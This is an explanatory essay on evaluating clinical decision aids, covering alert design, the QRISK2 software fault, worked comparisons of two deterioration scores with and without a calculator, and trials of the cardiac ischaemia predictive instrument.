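A modal alert blocks the screen until the user responds, while a non-modal alert appears beside the work and lets the user carry on. In *Making electronic prescribing alerts more effective* (2011), Scott, Shah and colleagues compared the two. They gave 24 junior doctors 30 simulated prescribing tasks each and randomly assigned each task a modal alert, a non-modal alert or no alert.

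Both modal and non-modal alerts reduced errors. The odds of an error were 11.6 times higher without an alert than with a modal one, and 3.2 times higher than with a non-modal one. The abstract describes doctors as "11.6 times less likely" to make an error, which overstates the effect if errors were common. For example, if doctors made errors in half of the tasks without an alert, these odds ratios would mean errors in about 8% of tasks with a modal alert and 24% with a non-modal one, or roughly sixfold and twofold reductions.

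A blocking alert makes people read it once. It is still new to them in a 30-task simulation, but the novelty soon wears off on a ward. *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds* (2012) found that junior doctors nearly always ignored the alerts and never mentioned them to anyone on the round. They had little reason to, because the senior doctors made the decisions and the juniors only typed them in. Changing the alert's colour or position would not have helped. An evaluator should find out who enters the orders and who makes the decisions, and count how many alerts reach the person who decides.

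Alerts that block clinicians' work can also damage the data. In *General practitioner and nurse practitioner attitudes towards electronic reminders in primary care*, clinicians found forced reminders the most irritating. Some worried that colleagues entered incorrect information to get past them, or changed how they worked to avoid triggering them. With a score, a doctor could tick "not confused" without doing the mental test, and the next program to use the record would treat the tick as a finding. However, cautious and less experienced clinicians valued these reminders.

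Hospitals can reserve the strongest alerts for the most serious cases. *Effects of a computerized feedback intervention on safety performance by junior doctors* describes an English hospital with four levels of alert: a complete block, a warning that the doctor can override with a password, a box to tick, and a message that requires no response. An alert can also specify what would resolve it. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing* (2026) describes one that interrupts when a doctor orders antibiotics for a streptococcal throat infection without a positive test. The doctor can clear it by removing the order or ordering the test. Alerts about urgent decisions also carry a regulatory burden, because the FDA treats time-critical software as a medical device.

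*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review, found that alerts improved prescribing in eight of 13 randomised trials and in 50 of 56 before-and-after studies. The randomised trials give the fairer estimate, because before-and-after results also include the effects of other changes made over the same period. Ten of the 13 trials did not report patient outcomes. One of the eight trials in which prescribing improved ended early because of unintended consequences, so an alert can do harm even when it changes prescribing as intended.

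A hospital that wants to test its own alert can use a design from a trial of sepsis warnings. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes the design for 45 wards in five hospitals. The software runs on every ward from the first day, but its alerts stay hidden from staff until their ward's scheduled switch. Researchers can then compare patients who triggered a hidden alert with patients who triggered a visible one. This avoids comparing patients whose alerts staff responded to with patients whose alerts they didn't, because those groups may differ in how ill they are.

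### A seven-year fault in a heart risk calculator

A doctor who adds up a score wrongly affects one patient, while a software fault is rarer but can affect patients at thousands of practices. QRISK2 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, and British GPs use it to decide whom to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Many practices used a version built into SystmOne, a record system from the company TPP. The British device regulator announced that this version had given some patients scores that were too high or too low because of "code mapping errors" (MHRA, 2016).

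Practice records store diagnoses and treatments as codes, so a calculator needs a list of the codes that count towards each of its inputs. If the list leaves out a code for a condition, the calculator treats patients with that code as free of the condition, and if the list includes a wrong code, the calculator counts a risk factor for patients who don't have it.

According to NHS England's letter to practices, reproduced in Pulse's *In full* (2016), the fault may have affected scores since 2009, and TPP identified it in April 2016. It arose when the software filled in the calculator from the record, or when a practice searched its records for patients at high risk. The score was right if a doctor cleared the form and typed in the values, so the formula was sound and only the automatic step had failed.

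Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) put the number of affected patients at up to 270,000. The MHRA said that a limited number were affected and judged the overall risk to be low. These descriptions can both be true because most of the errors were small. According to the letter, the main danger was to patients whose corrected score fell on the other side of a treatment threshold. Doctors generally considered statins at a ten-year risk of 20% until 2014 and at 10% after that. The letter gave first priority to people not taking statins whose score had been below 20% but was now 20% or more. The average practice had to review up to about 100 patients.

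The error went unnoticed for so long because a risk of 9% looks as plausible as one of 12%, and a doctor who sees one patient at a time has nothing to compare it with. A second opinion would not have revealed it, because every doctor who opened this calculator for the same patient got the same wrong answer.

To test for a similar fault, an evaluator can let the software fill in the score for a sample of patients, then clear the form, enter the values by hand from the full notes and compare the results. If 300 randomly chosen patients show no difference, the share of patients with a wrong score is probably below 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). However, a random sample will contain few patients with rare codes, and any of those codes could be mapped wrongly. It is safer to add an invented patient with a known correct score for every code on the list, and to rerun the whole set whenever the supplier updates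 the software or the codes change.

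## Deciding whether a score suits its setting, with and without an aid

After measuring mistakes, cognitive load and the effects of interruption, an evaluator must decide whether to recommend the score. The verdict should name the score, the users, the setting and the aid, since changing any of these can reverse it. A hospital can act on the verdict "nurses on this ward can use score B if they have the calculator" and check a year later whether it still holds.

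### Comparing two scores for one ward

Suppose a surgical ward wants a score to identify patients who are about to deteriorate. Score A is a checklist with one point per item. Score B divides each item into several bands worth different points. On past records, B has a sensitivity of 88% and A has a sensitivity of 80%, both at a specificity of 70%. The ward could also give nurses a calculator for B.

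All these figures are invented except B's error rates by hand, which come from the Oxford ward that Clifton and colleagues studied. Staff there missed about 33% of due alerts (m) and recorded an alert for about 1.5% of the sets where none was due (f).

| | m | f | Sensitivity as executed | Specificity as executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A by hand | 5% | 2% | 76.4% | 70.1% |
| B by hand | 33% | 1.5% | 59.1% | 78.9% |
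| B with the calculator | 2% | 1% | 86.4% | 69.9% |

The sensitivities come from the formula for accuracy as executed:

- A by hand: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.764
- B by hand: 0.88 × 0.67 + 0.12 × 0.015 ≈ 0.591
- B with the calculator: 0.88 × 0.98 + 0.12 × 0.01 ≈ 0.864

If nurses have to score by hand, the ward should choose A, even though B predicts better on past records. With the calculator, B detects ten more than A of every 100 patients who deteriorate, at almost the same specificity.

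This assumes that nurses open the calculator for every patient. If they open it for a share u, and nobody flags the others, B's sensitivity is u × 0.864. It matches A, which nurses are assumed to use every time, when

u = 0.764 / 0.864 ≈ 0.88.

B therefore needs the calculator in about 88% of cases to find as many patients as A.

The 88% target is a little too strict because it ignores specificity. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorate. At 88% use, B finds as many of them as A does, but it wrongly flags about 240 of the other 900 patients, compared with about 269 for A, because a patient whom nobody scores can't set off a false alert. If the ward would accept ten unnecessary alerts to find one more patient, it can subtract a tenth of the false alerts from the number of patients found. A then gets 76.4 − 26.9 = 49.5, and B at full use gets 86.4 − 27.1 = 59.3, so B needs only 83% use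 to match A. If the ward would accept only five unnecessary alerts, B needs 70% use. Before anyone sees the results, the staff who answer the alerts should help to decide how many unnecessary alerts are acceptable for each extra patient found.

The break-even point also depends on the other assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and asks how much use B needs to match A's sensitivity:

| Change | Use needed |
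|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Nurses who don't open the calculator score B by hand | 63% |
| Nurses forget A for one patient in five | 71% |
| Nurses miss 15% of A's due alerts instead of 5% | 79% |
| B's sensitivity on past records is really 84% | 93% |
| Nurses miss 12% of B's due alerts even with the calculator | 98% or more |

The ward may not need a calculator if some of the Oxford mistakes were good clinical judgement. If nurses miss only 8% of due alerts, Clifton and colleagues' most generous estimate, B by hand has a sensitivity of 81% and does better than A. If they miss 17%, the share for patients who stayed unwell, B's sensitivity is 73% and it does worse than A. The two scores do equally well when nurses miss about 13% of B's due alerts. The ward should therefore find out why nurses' totals are wrong before it pays for a calculator. It should also make the same allowance for judgement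 when it assesses A.

### How much clinicians use a calculator

Real use is often far below any of these break-even points. *Adaptive design of a clinical decision support tool* (Mann, Hess and colleagues, 2019) reports early figures from the Wisconsin and Utah trial of respiratory infection scores. Six months after launch, clinicians completed the calculator on 17% of occasions in one health system and 5% in the other. The team then gave more training and adjusted the tool, but after a year the figures were 14% and 4%. By this paper's count, the first trial, at a single centre, had reached 68%. Even that rate would be too low for B to match A if nobody scored the remaining patients.

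When nurses use the aid for 17% of patients, B would find only 15% of all patients who deteriorate if nurses left the other patients unscored, or 64% if they scored them by hand.

In one system, the adult sore throat calculator took only one click to find and four to complete. More than 75 clinicians at 14 clinics gave reasons other than the clicking for not using the tool. Some had missed the training, and some found that the prompt came too early in the visit. Others had learned the criteria and no longer needed the tool.

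A clinician who has learned the criteria may make the same decision without opening the calculator, so an unopened calculator doesn't always mean that a patient went undetected. Evaluators should count the decisions clinicians make as well as how often they open the calculator.

Before launch, 12 clinicians tried the tool in simulations and three used it in six real consultations. Tests this small can reveal a badly placed button but can't predict how many clinicians will still open the tool a year later.

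### Whether a score should work without a computer

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, who built AgentScore, want scores that people can work out at the bedside without software. They argue that clinicians can remember and audit such scores, and that hospitals can use them without computing infrastructure. In *AHRQ White Paper*, written on decision rules for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, Ebell (2010) instead wants the patient's record to fill in the data and do the calculation automatically.

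These positions conflict less than they seem to. Ebell also wants rules to be easy to use at the point of care, and an electronic record can calculate a checklist with one point per item as well as any other score. A hospital has to choose between accuracy and ease of use only when the more accurate score is too hard to do by hand. Ebell recommends automation only for rules that meet several conditions, including evidence, which few rules have, that they improve outcomes that matter to patients.

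Poor settings are the best argument for a score that needs no computer. In a clinic without a working computer or phone, B by hand finds 59 of 100 patients and A finds 76. But a clinic with phones may lack a laboratory, so it can run a calculator but can't get the urea result for CURB-65. Some AgentScore items also need good records. The cystic fibrosis checklist has an item for days of intravenous antibiotics, with a limit of 15 in hospital or 20 at home. A clinic without computers may struggle to count those days.

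Outages are a weak reason to prefer A. If nurses can still score B by hand when the system is down, B's average sensitivity stays above A's until the system is down 37% of the time. Even if nobody scores anyone during an outage, B stays ahead until downtime reaches about 11.5%, or nearly three hours a day. However, an outage affects every patient on the ward at once, so the hospital still needs a backup.

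**Memorability.** Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues count a score as memorable if its items are yes-or-no, worth one point each and not combined in complicated ways. They did not test whether anyone could remember such a score. The Ottawa Ankle Rules are short and unweighted, yet most doctors in the Canadian survey could not pick out the components. The mathematical description of AgentScore starts from measurements that a program has already summarised, for example as a change over time. A user without that program has to remember both the cut-off and how to work out the summary.

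The best format for audit depends on what the auditor wants to check. Anyone can check the logic of a paper checklist by reading it, whereas the coding fault in the QRISK2 software went unnoticed for years. But software can store the inputs, the time and the version used for every patient, while a doctor who scores a patient mentally leaves at most a total to audit. If staff can also work out the score by hand, they can check the software's answer.

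Automatic calculation is most useful for scores like B, where most mistakes come from looking up points. In the example, a calculator with the same error rates would raise A's sensitivity by only about two percentage points, to 78.6%. Automation also depends on having the inputs in time, and the confusion item in CURB-65 often isn't available in time.

Supporters of automation also expect it to make clinicians use rules more often. In a British survey, *GPs’ familiarity with and use of cardiovascular clinical prediction rules*, many GPs reported using a rule in most or all cases when their software included it. But GPs may overestimate their own use, and suppliers may have built in the rules that GPs already favoured. Trumble (2016) interviewed ten emergency physicians in Calgary about adding rules for CT scans to the ordering system. Eight were in favour, but more than half said that their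 thinking begins before they order. A rule on the order screen may therefore appear after they have decided whether to scan.

Missing equipment or persistently low use of the calculator can justify using a less accurate score every day. Downtime and forgetting don't justify that, but they are good reasons to keep a paper backup and practise with it.

### The cardiac ischaemia instrument

Researchers have built one heart score into several kinds of aid and run trials of it. Emergency doctors have to decide which patients with chest pain need a coronary care unit. In the early 1980s, Michael Pozen and colleagues published a formula that estimates the probability of cardiac ischaemia from four facts in the patient's history and three findings on the electrocardiogram. Cardiac ischaemia is a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, which causes heart attacks and unstable angina (chest pain that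 may lead to a heart attack).

Corey and Merenstein (1987) point out in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument* that, in the original studies, a research assistant calculated the probability on a programmable calculator and gave it to the doctor. Unnecessary admissions fell by 30%. These studies tested whether the probability influenced doctors, but not whether doctors could or would calculate it themselves.

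In a 1984 letter, *Predictive Instrument to Improve Coronary-Care-Unit Admission Practices*, an emergency physician also questioned the instrument's safety because the rate of false negative diagnoses was 2.5% without it and 3.3% with it. A study would need several thousand patients in each group to tell whether a difference that small was real.

Corey and Merenstein replaced the assistant with a worksheet at a 250-bed community hospital in Pittsburgh. Doctors looked up the probability in a table, which took 30 to 60 seconds. During a randomised phase, staff enrolled 58 of 462 eligible patients (12.6%). The researchers then dropped the consent form and the randomisation, which they thought had put busy staff off, and cut their own presence to a weekly visit. Use fell to two of 71 patients (2.8%).

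The six doctors who had used the worksheet most all said it told them nothing new, and only one said it took too much time, so a faster calculator would probably not have helped. The researchers calculated that the 30% fall in the original trial meant a changed decision for only one patient in 16, and suggested that doctors therefore seldom saw the benefit. Doctors also lost confidence when an obvious heart attack got the same probability as a harmless-looking old abnormality on the tracing.

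The next form was a laminated pocket card listing the probabilities. In *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, Green and Mehr (1997) gave residents at a small rural hospital the cards in alternate weeks. Residents sent 57% of patients to coronary care in weeks with the cards and 53% in weeks without.

However, the figure had been 90% a few years earlier and had already fallen to 56% before the trial began. In between, Green had described the instrument at a departmental conference. Months after the trial, residents could remember the factors on the card but not the probabilities. Green and Mehr also tried a simple tally, which was positive if a patient had more than two of the factors. It predicted heart attacks about as well as the formula and the residents did.

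This supports the argument for simple scores, since the residents seem to have gained from learning what to look for without doing any sums. But the evidence comes from one hospital, with 59 heart attacks across four periods. The talk may not explain all of the improvement, because many of the residents were replaced between the first period and the second, and colleagues often questioned unnecessary admissions at conferences.

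Hagen (1997), in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, names two weaknesses of the original instrument. It needed a programmable calculator, and one of the findings on the ECG tracing was fairly subjective. The developers addressed both by building the instrument into the electrocardiograph. *An on-line computerized ECG program* (1989) describes how they adapted the variables to the machine and programmed the formula into a Hewlett-Packard model, which could then print the probability above the tracing automatically. Because the variables had changed, the developers also had to establish the new version's accuracy.

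Sarasin, Reymond and colleagues (1994), in *Impact of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)*, switched the printed probability on and off in alternate months at a hospital in Geneva. When inexperienced doctors saw patients with ischaemia, the printout cut the time to a decision by 0.7 hours (19%). It did not change deaths or how appropriate the decisions were, but the decisions were already very accurate. The analysis of 418 patients left out another 111 who had stayed in the department overnight, which is a weakness in a study of how long patients stay.

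A much larger American trial, *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998), covered 10,689 patients at ten hospitals. The benefit was clearest among unsupervised residents, who sent home 56% of patients when they had the printout and 45% when they did not. In hospitals with plenty of coronary care beds, admissions to those beds among patients without ischaemia fell only from 15% to 12%, and the overall change in where patients went was not statistically significant. Doctors appropriately admitted 96% of patients with a heart attack or unstable angina, with or without the printout. The paper estimates that nationwide use could prevent more than 200,000 unnecessary hospital stays, a bold extrapolation given how much the effects varied between hospitals and doctors.

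A related instrument for clot-dissolving drugs showed a similar pattern. *Use of the electrocardiograph-based thrombolytic predictive instrument* (2002) reports a trial of 1,197 heart attack patients at 28 hospitals. Overall, 62% received the drugs when the instrument's probability was printed, and 61% when it was not. When the emergency department had to consult a doctor by telephone, the figures were 63% with the printout and 47% without it. The trial compared several groups, so chance may account for some of the differences. Still, both American trials suggest that a printed probability helps most where experienced doctors are not at hand.

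The printout made little difference in a study of rural hospitals, where it should have helped. Westfall, Van Vorst and colleagues (2006), in *Triage and Diagnosis of Chest Pain in Rural Hospitals*, tested it on 1,861 patients at 11 sites in Colorado, none of which had a cardiologist based nearby. Diagnostic accuracy for heart attacks was 89.0% with the printout and 86.8% without it, which was not a significant difference, and decisions about where to send patients hardly changed.

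The average also doesn't show a possible harm. False positives fell from 13.2% of patients to 9.7%, but false negatives rose from 0% to 1.3%, or about 11 of 846 patients. Westfall and colleagues write that the small changes were consistently towards better care, but this overlooks the rise in false negatives. If the percentages are correct, that rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though the team often lacked the later tests needed to confirm a heart attack in patients who moved to another hospital.

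The aid had also become easier to miss. The newest version printed two reports, only one of which showed the probability, and the researchers found several occasions when the doctor was not seeing that one. Staff could also bypass the calculation. Nobody recorded whether doctors had used the probability, so the trial can't show whether it was unhelpful or doctors hadn't read it. The hospitals depended on 16 borrowed machines because only two manufacturers sold the software. A paper card would have avoided that problem, although the Pittsburgh doctors had shown that paper is easy to ignore.

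### Checks that continue in live use

The Colorado trial shows why a hospital should record use of an aid from the first day. For a paper form, it can number the forms and compare the count with the number of eligible patients, as Corey and Merenstein did. For software, it can produce weekly reports on how often the prompt appeared and what clinicians did at each step, as Mann and colleagues did. If clinicians drop out between the prompt and the calculator, that suggests a different problem than if they drop out between the result and the order.

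If use is around 88%, an evaluator needs to check about 450 eligible patients to estimate it to within three percentage points. One audit soon after launch is not enough, because use may be high while researchers are visiting and fall when they leave.

Error rates need checking at the same time, because two acceptable figures can combine into a bad one. Suppose that nurses open B's calculator for 92% of patients and miss 8% of due alerts when they do. With f still at 1%, the sensitivity is

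0.92 × (0.88 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.01) ≈ 0.746,

which is below A's 0.764.

Each user's learning curve should track how often they use the aid as well as their mistakes. If a nurse stops opening the calculator but still makes the right decisions, she may have learned the score. If she stops opening it and misses more alerts, she needs help or the tool needs changing.

The hospital has to decide which score staff will use during outages. In the example, A is the better choice because it works better by hand, but only if nurses have practised it. The same total means different things on A and B, so the paper form should state which score it is and what total requires action. The hospital can test whether nurses find and complete the form by running a drill with invented patients and the calculator switched off.

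The hospital should also write down in advance what would make it withdraw the aid:

- a software fault that puts patients on the wrong side of the threshold, in which case it should stop using the aid at once and look for patients already affected
- a combination of use and mistakes that leaves the aid worse than the alternative in two audits in a row, after an attempt to fix the cause
- evidence that users accept wrong results they could have caught, if training and redesign don't help
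- a change in laboratory units, available tests or patients that makes the original accuracy figures unreliable, until someone has repeated the tests

Low use alone is not always a reason to withdraw an aid. The residents in Green and Mehr's study made equally good decisions with and without the cards, so their hospital could probably have withdrawn the cards permanently. It would still have had to teach the factors to each new group of residents.
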